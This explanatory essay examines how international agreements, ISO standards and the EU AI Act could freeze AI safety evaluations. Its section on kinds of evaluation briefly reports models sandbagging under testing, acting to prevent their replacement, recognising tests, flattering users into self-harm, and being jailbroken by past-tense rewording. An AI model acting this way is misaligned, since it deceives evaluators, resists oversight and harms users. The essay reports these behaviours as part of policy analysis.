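# How international compliance rules could freeze today's AI safety evaluations

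## AI safety evaluations and how a test becomes an international requirement

An AI safety evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model can do, what it tends to do, and what a determined user can make it do. Developers run these tests before they release a model, and government institutes and specialist firms run others. Companies and governments now base release decisions partly on the results, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific survey with more than 100 expert contributors. Most of this testing is still voluntary, but a few jurisdictions have begun to turn parts of it into law. The more that do so, the stronger the case for common rules, because a company that sells one model in forty countries does not want to run different tests for each.

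An international rule has to name something that a company can do and an inspector can check. Suppose that in 2027 a group of countries agrees that every large model must refuse 98% of a fixed list of harmful requests before it goes on sale. The list is sensible at the time. By 2029, developers have trained their models on similar requests, and every model on the market passes. Experts now worry mainly about software agents that act for days at a time, which the list does not cover. A few laboratories have better tests, but the old one stays compulsory because every government that signed would have to approve a replacement. Companies keep paying for the old test and advertising the certificate. Ossification means that a required test stays in force after better methods exist, or after it has stopped measuring the risk.

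The example is invented. Whether the same thing happens to real tests, and how often, is an empirical matter.

### Kinds of evaluation

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which lets people compare models. One popular benchmark measures how reliably a model completes software tasks that take human professionals anything from seconds to hours. Benchmarks are easy to repeat and produce a number, which makes them attractive to anyone drafting a rule. But a model that scores well may not perform as well in real use. Bengio, Clare and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers gave language models extra training to sound warm and empathetic. The warmer models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, yet their benchmark scores were close to those of more reliable models.

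In red-teaming, people or programs try to make a model behave harmfully or break its safeguards. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) cites a competition that produced more than 60,000 successful exploits against 19 AI systems in live use. Unlike a fixed list, a red team can adapt to the system it is testing. One successful attack proves that a weakness exists, but failing to find one proves much less. The outcome depends on who is on the team, what instructions they have, how many rounds they get and which tools the model can reach, so two competent teams may reach different findings about the same model. This makes red-teaming awkward as a legal test, because a company will want to know in advance what passing involves.

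Dangerous-capability tests look for knowledge or skill that could do serious damage, however the model usually behaves. In virology, researchers found that leading models had overtaken PhD-level experts at helping to develop laboratory protocols. A positive result like this is fairly solid, but a negative one may only mean that the testers failed to draw the ability out. In some experiments, models have performed worse under evaluation than elsewhere, which researchers call sandbagging. Testers sometimes use a "helpful-only" version of the model, one without trained refusals, to get closer to the most it can do. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues still conclude that current tests cannot yet rule out any given harmful capability.

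Propensity tests concern what a model tends to do with its abilities. Researchers stage a scenario, such as one in which the model learns that a successor will replace it, and watch whether it acts to prevent this, as some models have done. Such a scenario can show that a behaviour is possible, but it is harder to say how often it would occur in ordinary use, especially because a model that recognises a test may behave differently. Testers can also miss a tendency altogether. In April 2025, OpenAI's evaluations did not detect that its model GPT-4o agreed with and flattered users excessively, which led it to affirm unhealthy behaviour in some of them, including self-harm.

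Human uplift studies measure people's performance by having one group attempt a task with AI help and another without it. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports a randomised trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. AI help made no significant difference to whether they completed a core set of biology tasks. Of all the evaluation methods, this one comes closest to measuring the harm people fear, because it accounts for an attacker's clumsiness and limited skill. It is also slow: the title dates the models to mid-2025, and developers had released stronger ones by the time the results appeared in February 2026. By July, several developers were reporting that their own evaluations could no longer rule out a "high" risk of biological misuse.

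### How mature the methods are

Both international reports describe work on this toolkit as immature. Bengio, Clare and colleagues call research into metrics for AI capabilities and real-world impacts "immature and fragmented". They also describe an "evaluation gap", meaning that performance in pre-release tests does not reliably predict usefulness or risk after release. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues call the field of AI auditing "developing but still immature" and say its benchmarks are regularly "introduced, improved on, gamed, and saturated". A benchmark is saturated when so many models score near the top that it no longer separates them.

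The agreement between the two reports carries slightly less weight because they are not fully independent. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs one and sits on the steering committee of the other, the Singapore text, which openly draws on the first. Still, it would be hard to assemble a broader group of contributors. More than 30 countries and international organisations nominated advisers to the first report, and over 100 people from 13 countries, including staff of the leading developers, contributed to the Singapore text.

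Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 AI safety benchmarks in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* Of these, 170 test only for risks their designers defined beforehand, for example with a fixed list of known attack prompts, and two look for behaviour nobody had foreseen. In 166, the main or only result is a pass rate, which gives a mild lapse the same weight as a catastrophic one. Thirty-six distinguish degrees of harm, and only 14 of those give a principled reason for the distinctions. A government that made a typical current benchmark compulsory would lock in a test for failures already known when it was designed.

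On child sexual abuse material, though, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues judge the science comparatively mature, and see standardisation and adoption as the main obstacle. They also think existing methods could have prevented some recent AI incidents if companies had applied them. Here a binding rule would probably help, and waiting for a better science of evaluation would do some harm. Bengio, Clare and colleagues call the choice between acting early and waiting for proof the "evidence dilemma", because acting early may entrench measures that do not work, while waiting may leave people exposed in the meantime.

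### From research method to international requirement

A test usually hardens in stages, and with each stage more people must agree before anyone can change it.

A test begins as published practice. A research group releases it, other groups adopt it, and the owner can change it at any time. ARC Prize, a foundation that runs a well-known series of reasoning benchmarks, has changed its tests more than once. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), its technical report, announced a switch from static puzzles to interactive games, the first major change of format since 2019. The foundation could make this change without a vote, and anyone who disliked the new version could ignore it.

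The next stage is guidance, in which a government institute, an industry body or a group of states recommends the method. That body must now approve any change, normally after consulting the firms concerned, but a developer who knows a better method can use it and explain why. The G7's reporting framework, which grew out of its Hiroshima AI Process, is at this stage. At least 20 developers have voluntarily published accounts under it of how they identify and evaluate risks.

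A technical standard goes further, describing a procedure closely enough for a laboratory to follow and an auditor to check. The best-known publishers of such standards are the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and its sister body for electrical technology, the IEC. Under their shared Directives, technical committees and subcommittees develop and maintain the texts. National standards bodies send the delegates and cast the votes, so the people who invented a method have at most one voice among many. The European standards committee, CEN, does not review the standards it shares with ISO, according to its *Review of European Standards*. The European version stands if ISO confirms its text, and is revised under ISO's lead if ISO decides on a revision. A European regulator who thinks a shared test is obsolete therefore has to persuade a worldwide committee.

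Then a law may cite the standard. In the European Union, the Commission can request a standard and publish a reference to it. Anyone who follows the standard then has a "presumption of conformity", which means authorities presume that they comply with the law it covers. After that, a new method counts only once the standards organisation has revised the text and the public authority has recognised the new edition. If legislators have copied the method into the statute itself, only legislators can remove it.

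The last stage is mutual recognition, in which countries agree to accept each other's test results or certificates so that companies don't have to repeat the work. A country that then improves its own test can keep accepting foreign certificates based on the old test, in which case the improvement binds only domestic firms, or it can refuse them and reopen the agreement. In practice, therefore, the partners change the method together.

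Bengio, Clare and colleagues describe the tradeoffs of international coordination. It can keep firms from moving to wherever the rules are laxest and prevent incompatible national standards from splitting markets. But it also gives governments less room to experiment, and countries with different priorities may take a long time to negotiate. The lost room to experiment matters more for AI testing than for shipping container dimensions, because AI testing is an immature field and experimentation is what such a field needs most.

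Companies gain a commercial interest in a test as it becomes a fixed requirement. For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) surveyed leaders in industry, government and civil society, who ranked specifications for top-tier red-teaming second among the most cost-effective steps in AI security. According to the paper's disclosure statement, three of its authors work for Irregular, a firm that sells red-teaming and audits and could profit if governments followed the advice. RAND, the research institute where several other authors work, asked independent reviewers to check for any such influence, and the recommendation may well be right. But once the specification was in force, firms that sell red-teaming would have equipment, staff and contracts tied to it, and would be among the few with the expertise to sit on the committee that revises it.

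Some methods skip stages, and a law doesn't have to name a method. A state-of-the-art clause, for example, obliges companies to use the best current methods without listing them. How much a rule can freeze depends on whether it specifies the duty to test, the procedure, the list of tasks or the pass mark. A duty to test goes out of date much more slowly than a list of tasks, which can be obsolete within months.

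### The pace of AI and the pace of standards

ARC Prize's latest benchmark, ARC-AGI-3, gives an unusually clean measurement of how fast that can happen. It consists of turn-based games without instructions, in which the player must explore, work out the goal and then reach it. The scoring, described in the paper that introduced the benchmark, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), compares the number of actions the AI took on each level with a human baseline, then averages across levels and games to give a total between 0 and 100%. About 500 members of the public supplied the baseline, and humans can solve every game.

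When ARC-AGI-3 launched in March 2026, every leading model scored below 1%. The best, Anthropic's Opus 4.6, scored 0.50% (Buntz, 2026, *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark*). In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that OpenAI's new model scored 62.7% on the standard setup and 99.9% on an adapted one. On 17 November, ARC Prize's *Results* listed its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, at 100% on the adapted setup. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup (Faisal, 2026, *ARC Prize 2026*).

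The gap between the two figures comes from the harness, the software around a model that controls what it can remember and which tools it can use. The standard harness gives every model the same bare interface and lets it carry forward only the notes it writes for itself. The adapted one preserves the model's hidden reasoning from move to move and condenses long histories. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had reported in July that these two features alone tripled the score of an earlier model. If a legal requirement specified a "score on ARC-AGI-3" but not the harness, whoever ran the test could change the score by about 30 percentage points through their choice of harness.

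Even the designers misjudged how long the test would stay hard. Before the launch, they expected that AI systems would keep needing more actions than people to solve a game. Six months later, GPT-6 Astra, on the adapted setup, used fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels. ARC Prize responded at once by publishing both kinds of score side by side, and it plans to launch a successor, ARC-AGI-4, in the first quarter of 2027.

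ISO reviews each of its standards at least every five years, and the responsible committee can start a review sooner if it sees the need. If a committee had adopted ARC-AGI-3 as an international standard on the day of its launch, the first required review would have been due in March 2031. The adapted score passed 99% in roughly a tenth of that time. A review may also end without a revision. The subcommittee responsible for ISO 9001, the widely used quality management standard, kept the 2015 text after its five-yearly review, as reported in SecurityWorldMarket's *ISO 9001 gets a quality check*.

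The comparison has limits. ARC-AGI-3 measures general reasoning and was never a safety test, and on the standard setup it still separates one model from another. ISO 9001 describes how an organisation should run its processes, and that kind of content stays valid for a long time. But the numbers do show that a fixed set of tasks can go from impossible to trivial well within one review period. This is a serious problem for dangerous-capability tests, which are reassuring only while models fail them. Once a model completes every task in a test of hacking skill, the result can no longer support a claim that the model is safe, and the testers need harder tasks. For this reason, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues list harder cyber evaluations among their priorities.

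Thresholds can become outdated as quickly as tasks. Some current rules decide which models need closer scrutiny by how much computing power was used to train them. Developers have since learned to improve performance by using more computing power when the model answers, which a training threshold does not capture.

### Four effects of a required test

People who warn of ossification tend to have several different things in mind, and a test can suffer from one without the others.

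Slow revision is the most obvious way that compliance rules could freeze a safety test. It can be measured by the revision lag, which is the time between good evidence that a required test is inadequate and a change in the requirement. A test's age alone doesn't show that revision is too slow, since an old test may still be a good one.

Teaching to the test means raising a score without improving the quality it is meant to measure. The economist Charles Goodhart noticed a similar problem in British monetary policy in the 1970s, and Goodhart's law is usually shortened to "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The psychologist Donald Campbell made much the same point about social statistics such as school test scores. Yu and colleagues apply both ideas to AI, arguing that fixed safety metrics invite gaming. For example, a developer could raise a model's refusal rate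 by training it on prompts like those in the test. Yet researchers have bypassed safety training just by putting a harmful request into the past tense, so a high refusal rate on one wording may be weak evidence that the model will refuse another.

Pressure is not the only source of error. A test may have measured the wrong thing from the start, which is a matter of construct validity, the degree to which a test measures what its makers say it measures. Most safety benchmarks rely on a proxy, something measured in place of the outcome that matters. Refusal rate is a common proxy for harm, and Yu and colleagues show how loosely the two can be connected. On one benchmark Claude 3 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, refused 97.8% of prompts about self-harm and 95.1% of prompts involving hate or toxicity, which looks like nearly equal safety. They then multiplied each failure rate by the share of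 such requests in real chat logs:

exposure = (1 − refusal rate) × prevalence

The estimated rates were about 1 harmful exchange per 100,000 queries for self-harm and 7 for hate, a difference that the refusal rates don't show. These estimates also don't measure how bad each exchange would be. Fixing a test in a rule does the most damage when the test had poor validity to begin with, because the rule then preserves the error.

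Crowding out happens when required tests take money, staff or attention away from methods that no rule requires. A safety team with a fixed budget and a filing deadline will do the compulsory tests first. A requirement could also have the opposite effect, if it brings funding for laboratories and training for people who then work on better methods.

False assurance arises when people trust a passing result more than it deserves. A regulator may stop looking for problems, or a hospital may connect a certified model to patient records without doing its own checks. A poor test causes little false assurance if everyone knows it is poor.

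| Effect | What would show it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Slow revision | Years pass between good evidence of a fault and a change in the requirement | Regulators amend the rule soon after such evidence, or the old test still predicts the outcome well |
| Teaching to the test | Scores on the required test rise, while scores on a secret test of the same quality, or rates of real harm, do not improve | Both improve together |
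| Crowding out | Work on other methods shrinks after the rule takes effect, compared with a similar field or country without the rule | Other methods keep pace, or grow with money that the rule brings in |
| False assurance | Buyers or regulators relax their own checks, and certified systems fail in ways the certificate seemed to exclude | Certified systems fail measurably less often, or buyers treat the certificate as a minimum and keep checking |

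Crowding out will be the hardest of these to prove, because nobody can observe the method a laboratory would have developed under another rule. Revision lag will be the easiest, because its start and end can usually be dated.

Medicine, computer security and chemical regulation have had compulsory tests for decades, and AI is now getting its own. Five questions help us compare these tests. What did the test measure, and how close was that to the outcome people cared about? How did it become a fixed requirement? What went well or badly once it was compulsory? How long after good evidence of a fault was the test revised? Did a scandal, a court, a new technology or a review date set in advance finally change it?

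## International agreements on AI testing in 2026

In July 2026 a network of government institutes published a technical guide for AI evaluators, and that autumn governments signed two international declarations on AI testing. All three documents are voluntary guidance, and none makes a particular test compulsory. Their wording still matters because whoever drafts a binding rule will probably start from a text that governments have already signed.

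### The Call for Control and the Paris Declaration

*A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) is a one-page appeal about frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of the day. Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched it on 21 September. They ask companies to develop safety protocols that include "mandatory pre-deployment testing" and give qualified outside evaluators enough access to assess the risks. They ask governments and regional organisations to coordinate common standards, share reports of serious incidents and give every region access to trusted evaluation. They also ask members of the United Nations to explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross capability thresholds.

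"Mandatory" is weaker here than it sounds, because the signatories ask companies to write testing into their own protocols but do not commit to passing laws that require it. They name no test, pass mark or deadline.

Twenty-two leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission signed at the launch, including those of Germany, Canada, Australia, Singapore, Kenya and South Africa. The journalist Stanciuc (2026) reported the next day, in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, that the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India had not signed. The list stayed open, and more than 30 countries had signed by mid-October, according to the internet-policy specialist Komaitis (2026) in *AI Governance Needs an Internet-Style Network, Not a Global Overseer*.

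On 9 November, seven weeks after the Call, governments and companies signed a longer text at a meeting in Paris hosted by the French president, Emmanuel Macron. They committed to a common framework for evaluating frontier models, with technical standards and methods that "keep pace with advances in frontier model capabilities". They also agreed to publish their non-sensitive evaluation findings in a standardised format and to create a public repository that could hold red-teaming protocols, benchmarking tools and stress-test results.

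Developers promised to support testing by independent evaluators "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements", so a company that already restricts outside testers can continue to do so. The signatories made a firmer commitment to comply strictly with safety standards that national authorities establish or recognise. If a regulator later recognises a testing standard, the companies have already promised to follow it, so the Declaration could reinforce a fixed test without being amended.

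Published copies of the declaration list different signatories. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six states (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway) and ten companies, and notes that the statement is still open and "being updated". A copy from the following day, the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), adds Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone and omits the company Sakana AI. It also includes "verification" among the urgent priorities, a word missing from the Canadian copy. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral appear on both lists.

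*AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign the call, although the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussions. CeSIA, a French AI safety group, complained that the text is too weak, and it sets no shared limits on risk.

Neither the Call nor the Declaration has a ratification procedure or a penalty. On 12 November Britain and Norway signed a more modest text, the Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which covers sharing best practice in testing, among other things. The two ministers stated in the text that it creates no rights or obligations under international or domestic law. The Call and the Declaration carry no such disclaimer, but it is hard to see how anyone could take a signatory to court over them.

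### The Network's guide to running an evaluation

The Paris signatories left the testing methods to others, and named one group that could help make methods and results comparable between countries, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The Network began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its members are government bodies from Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and the United States. The United States is a member although it signed neither declaration, while China and India are not members. *Best Practice*, a 20-page document from July 2026, is the Network's first joint guidance.

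The guide is for third-party evaluators, organisations that test models they did not build. An evaluator measuring how much a model knows about software flaws, for example, first writes down the test's purpose and the exact skill it will measure, including what it leaves out. It then surveys public benchmarks, discards saturated ones, inspects the questions by hand where it can, and considers contamination, the possibility that the model may have trained on the questions or their format.

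Next the firm designs a protocol for prompting and scoring. It must score every model the same way, but it may vary the prompts, because a prompt that suits one model can fail to show what another can do. Adjusting prompts and settings to bring out a model's ability is called capability elicitation, and the firm must do this on different questions from those used for the final score. With 200 questions, it might explore with 4, tune on 150 and keep 46 for the final run. The Network counts failing to keep these sets separate among the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation.

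A small final set makes for an uncertain score. If the model answers half of the 46 questions correctly, the 95% margin of error is roughly

1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 46) ≈ 0.14

or 14 percentage points either way. The Network asks evaluators to report uncertainty of this kind. It also describes its suggested shares (70–80% of items for tuning, 20–30% for the final score) as a rule of thumb, which a very large test need not follow. That caveat is in a footnote, and an official turning the guide into a regulation could easily copy the percentages without it.

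During the run, the firm labels each version of its code, starts with small trials, keeps full logs and checks them for problems. For example, the model may have looked up the answers online. It may also have shown evaluation awareness, meaning it recognized that it was probably being tested, which can change how it behaves. Evaluators should report any remarks that suggest this awareness, but a model that makes none may still have noticed the test.

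For more detail on most of these steps, the Network refers readers to NIST AI 800-2, a guide to automated benchmark tests from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the US government's standards agency. The bibliography lists the guide as an "Initial Public Draft", and CAISI, the centre within NIST that represents the United States in the Network, had recently put it out for comment when members published their first areas of agreement in February. If NIST changes the draft, the international guide will point to a superseded text until the Network's ten members update it. Relying on a NIST document also gives the United States a good deal of influence over the detail, and NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) states that CAISI will "advocate for U.S. interests" there. NIST's text may well be the best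 available, but an evaluator in Nairobi who finds a fault in it has to persuade an American agency as well as the Network.

### Starting with what machines can score

The July guide covers automated evaluations, in which software grades the model's answers, often with the help of another language model. It leaves out red-teaming, tests of agents, propensity tests, human uplift studies, assessments that need subject-matter experts, and guidance on interpreting results. It does not mention interpretability audits, which examine a model's internal computations, even among its exclusions.

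The Network itself warns that automating the grading "can create selection pressure towards constructs that are readily machine-scoreable", and so favour convenient proxies. A computer can mark a multiple-choice test on virology in minutes, whereas the uplift trial with biology novices needed a real laboratory. The two tests measure different things, but an institute short of money will be tempted to run the cheaper one and draw conclusions about what the other measures. The Network wants evaluators to treat automation as a deliberate choice, check a sample of the automatic scores against human judgement, and use automated tests alongside other methods.

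The Network starts with automated tests because new evaluators will probably run these first, as they are easy to repeat on many models and give consistent results. New evaluators will also often have little money and mostly use benchmarks built by others. Shared advice can help them avoid basic errors such as tuning on the final test questions. The Network notes that much of the guidance applies to agents, and it lists more specialised sources on them. *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute, puts agents at the centre of the next round of work.

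These are good reasons for a first publication, and shared tests may even help a young field, as government benchmarks in speech recognition suggest. But the first method to receive joint international guidance, 20 months after the Network's founding, is the one that is easiest to standardise. The Paris signatories particularly emphasised cyber and weapons misuse, growing autonomy, misalignment and loss of control. A machine-scored test can measure some of the knowledge behind a cyberattack, but it reveals much less about what an agent will do over several days with access to real systems, which is closer to what people mean by loss of control.

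The promise of a standardised format could widen the gap. AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* reports that when Network members and companies discussed report templates in San Diego in December 2025, they could not agree on how flexible the templates should be. Less than a year later, heads of government committed to a standardised format anyway. If officials design it around the methods that already have joint guidance, it will have set fields for benchmark scores and perhaps a free-text field for everything else. A red team's report on a single strange attack would fit badly into such a form. The format could then crowd out this kind of work, though at present that is only a risk. The Network encourages a layered approach, and the Paris repository is supposed to have room for red-teaming protocols.

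### Proposals for a compact, an agency or a forum

Britain hopes to bring more countries into its planned agreement, the Manchester Compact, in 2027, when it holds the presidency of the G20, the group of major economies that includes the United States and China. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out the core principle that humans must always retain control over AI systems. The compact would ask for independent safety checks, incident reports and a way for people to step in, according to EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (2026). A list of approved checks would become outdated sooner than a general duty to have independent checks. AISI sees "significant limitations" in current safety methods and no reliable proof that they will work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI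 could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

Another concern is that Britain would negotiate common safeguards without having learned from a dedicated AI law of its own, because the prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants international agreement first (Business Quarter, *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation*, 2026). Krasodomski (2026) argues in *How the UK should push for safer AI* that the plan needs the United States and China on board. The Compact surely needs both countries if it is to have wide reach, but their participation would also make any detailed annex on testing very hard to amend, because the G20 works by consensus.

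In the summer, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* compared proposals from the heads of three leading AI developers. All three want outside testing before release, and each models his proposal on an existing regulator. Dario Amodei of Anthropic wants a US agency like the Federal Aviation Administration that could block releases from its first day. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind prefers a body like FINRA, through which the US securities industry regulates itself under federal supervision. Sam Altman of OpenAI proposes a US-led forum modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. It would certify countries, companies and safety standards, and use access to models and markets as leverage.

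| Text or proposal | Status in early December 2026 | What it fixes, or would fix, about tests | Who could change the tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call for Control | Signed, no legal force | That companies test before release and let outsiders evaluate | No one yet; a new institution might set standards |
| Paris Declaration | Signed, no legal force | A common framework and a standard format for results | Not stated |
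| Network's *Best Practice* | Published, voluntary | Steps for running automated tests | The ten members, with NIST for much of the detail |
| Manchester Compact | Proposed for 2027 | Independent safety checks | Open to negotiation |
| Amodei | Proposed | Outside testing, with power to block a release | A US federal agency |
| Hassabis | Proposed | Pre-release reviews, at first voluntary | An industry-funded body under federal oversight |
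| Altman | Proposed | Certificates for countries, companies and standards | A US-led international forum |

Amodei's agency could probably replace a test fastest, since it would need no foreign government's consent. Hassabis's body could have the money to hire good testers, but that money would come from the companies it tests. Its reviews could also become conditions for entering the market, so a test chosen for a voluntary trial might become compulsory before anyone had asked whether it was good enough for that. Under Altman's plan, a certificate would give access to markets, so every country or company that held one would have a reason to resist a harder test. Axios reports that critics fear regulatory capture, as large developers already have the lawyers and technical staff for a complicated certification process and start-ups do not.

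### A single institution or many institutes

Komaitis supports the Call's demand for testing and outside evaluation but doubts that a new global institution is wise. Too few public bodies can test a frontier model, so governments depend on companies for the evidence they need to regulate them. Komaitis proposes building that ability in many countries and connecting it, with the Internet as a precedent. One organisation develops the Internet's technical standards, others manage its addresses and names, and none of them runs all of it. After the Morris worm disrupted large parts of the network in 1988, more response teams formed in different countries and sectors, and from 1990 a forum called FIRST let them share what they learned. If AI testing were spread out in the same way, a researcher in Nairobi might notice a risk involving language or public services that an evaluator in Silicon Valley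 would miss.

This plan could help prevent ossification because an institute with a better idea could try it without asking a world body. Several institutes could also test the same model in different ways and compare their results. A single institution would be more likely to choose one method and defend it.

The best reply is that a network cannot make anyone take part. Computers follow the Internet's protocols because those that ignore them cannot connect. A developer that ignores an evaluation protocol loses nothing until a government steps in, and the researcher in Nairobi cannot examine a model whose owner refuses access. Komaitis concedes that AI is far more concentrated than the Internet and wants agreed routes to controlled access, but an association of institutes could not force a company to provide them. The Call's signatories also want somebody able to convene states when a model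 crosses a dangerous threshold. Such an event may leave little time for informal coordination. In *Statement*, written for the Future of Life Institute, an AI safety organisation, Aguirre (2026) made the related point in September that capacity-building is welcome but the urgency calls for practical solutions.

Spreading authority among institutes does not by itself keep standards up to date. Engineers specified a successor to the Internet's addressing system in the 1990s, but much of the Internet still uses the old one, partly because each operator gains little by switching before the others. Komaitis wants an evaluation in London to be comparable with one in Nairobi, so each institute would similarly gain little by changing its tests before the others.

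The two positions are more compatible than they look. A central body could have the authority needed to secure access to models and bring governments together, while competing groups of specialists are needed to invent and replace tests. The Call's proposed institution would also set standards, the part of its job most likely to slow the specialists down.

### Wording that could freeze a test

The Call and the Declaration name no test, so they contain nothing yet that could become obsolete. This is their best protection, and negotiators could lose it by adding a technical annex to make the promises look more serious.

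The commitment to "keep pace" is useful because critics of an outdated method can quote it, but it sets no review date, no body responsible for revision and no trigger for revision, such as a rule that a benchmark lapses once most new models pass it. The same signatories also call for a "predictable" regulatory framework, and companies that ask for predictability usually want to know next year's test today. When the two aims conflict, predictability is likely to win because it has a lobby behind it.

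Keeping scores comparable has a similar drawback. People can compare a 2027 score with a 2029 score only if the test has stayed the same, so each improvement to the test breaks the series. The Network's guidance partly addresses this by recommending that evaluators number each version of a test and record every setting. Institutes could then run the old and new versions side by side for a while before dropping the old one. The guidance also recommends checking for saturation before choosing a benchmark, but a rule that named the benchmark would remove that choice.

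Capability thresholds deserve the most caution. If states are to meet when a model crosses a threshold, they must agree on how to measure the capability, down to the harness, which made a large difference on ARC-AGI-3. Governments that had negotiated a threshold score would be reluctant to reopen it, even after the test had stopped working. They could instead agree on the ability that worries them, such as carrying out a cyberattack without human help, and let a technical body change how it tests for that ability.

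## Model evaluations under the EU AI Act and its Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, already requires companies to test the most capable AI models. It applies equally to any company that offers such a model on the European market, wherever the company is based. The Act does not specify particular tests. A voluntary Code of Practice supplies much of the detail for now, and technical standards may later replace it.

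### Article 55 and the companies it covers

Article 55 of the Act requires providers to evaluate their models "in accordance with standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". To find and reduce systemic risks, they must carry out and document adversarial testing, which means deliberately trying to make the model fail, for example through red-teaming. They must also assess and mitigate those risks, report serious incidents and keep their models secure.

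"Standardised" and "state of the art" are hard to satisfy together. A protocol becomes standard after many people have tried it and agreed on it, and by then researchers usually have something newer. The article does not rank the two, so an official who stressed standardisation would accept an established benchmark that everyone runs in the same way, while one who stressed the state of the art might expect a method that only three laboratories have used.

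The duty covers general-purpose models with systemic risk, which the Act ties to capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). The experts who led the drafting of the Code assumed that the duty would apply to 5 to 15 companies. In a statement reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they warned that hundreds of models could pass the threshold within a few years, and urged the Commission to update the threshold and explore criteria based on capability. Legislators fixed the threshold in 2024 as a proxy for capability, but the Commission has the power to make these changes.

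### What signing the Code changes

The Commission published the Code on 10 July 2025, after nine months of drafting by independent experts. The Safety and Security chapter of *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, sets out how a company can meet Article 55. The Commission and the AI Board, where member states are represented, then confirmed that the Code was adequate for this purpose. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 full signatories, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba are not on the list. A provider that does not sign must demonstrate compliance in another adequate way.

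The European Commission has promised to focus its enforcement for signatories on whether they follow the Code. This makes inspections more predictable but does not give signatories immunity, because the chapter states that following the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act.

The Commission's AI Office gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, obtain access to a model and require corrective measures. It can also impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (WSGR Data Advisor, 2026). In September, a spokesman said the Commission could also restrict, withdraw or recall a model in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

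These powers took effect on schedule, although legislators had delayed other parts of the Act. The AI Omnibus, a package of amendments, postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027, and to August 2028 for those built into regulated products (Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026)). High-risk systems are AI products with sensitive uses, such as recruitment software. The rules for them are separate from the duty to evaluate frontier models.

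### The state-of-the-art duty and its exception

Measure 3.2 of the chapter requires signatories to conduct "at least state-of-the-art model evaluations". The glossary defines best practice as the methods that providers of these models accept as the best at a given time. It defines the state of the art as a higher standard, at "the forefront of relevant research, governance, and technology".

The Code defines the standard it requires as higher than best practice, which helps keep evaluations from becoming outdated. If it required only best practice, the leading companies could keep an outdated test in force by all continuing to use it. Under the higher standard, a research group that develops a better method can in principle raise everyone's obligation without an amendment to the Code. European pollution law has long imposed a related duty to use the best available techniques.

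It is hard to tell which evaluation methods are state of the art, because a new method may be less reliable than the one it replaces and competent scientists may disagree about which is better. Under the Code, the company makes the initial choice and must be able to justify it to the AI Office on request. The Office can then draw on a panel of 60 independent experts and a lead scientific adviser, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

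The exception is in the chapter's first recital. Signatories will often need state-of-the-art methods "unless systemic risk can be conclusively ruled out" with less advanced ones. This is sensible for a model that cannot write a working program, since a simple test can show that it will not attack a power grid, without a week-long simulation. The exception should be very narrow for frontier models, because the Singapore Consensus concluded that current tests cannot yet rule out any given harmful capability. But the company is also the first to make this judgement, and it saves money if it decides that less advanced methods are enough.

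Before release, companies send the AI Office a Model Report explaining why they consider the model's risks acceptable. Measure 7.6 requires them to update the report if they have reason to think this justification no longer holds, and it lists a material improvement in evaluation methods as one example. Few testing rules make the regulated companies responsible for noticing scientific progress. Companies must also update the reports for their most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions.

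### Goals and methods in the chapter

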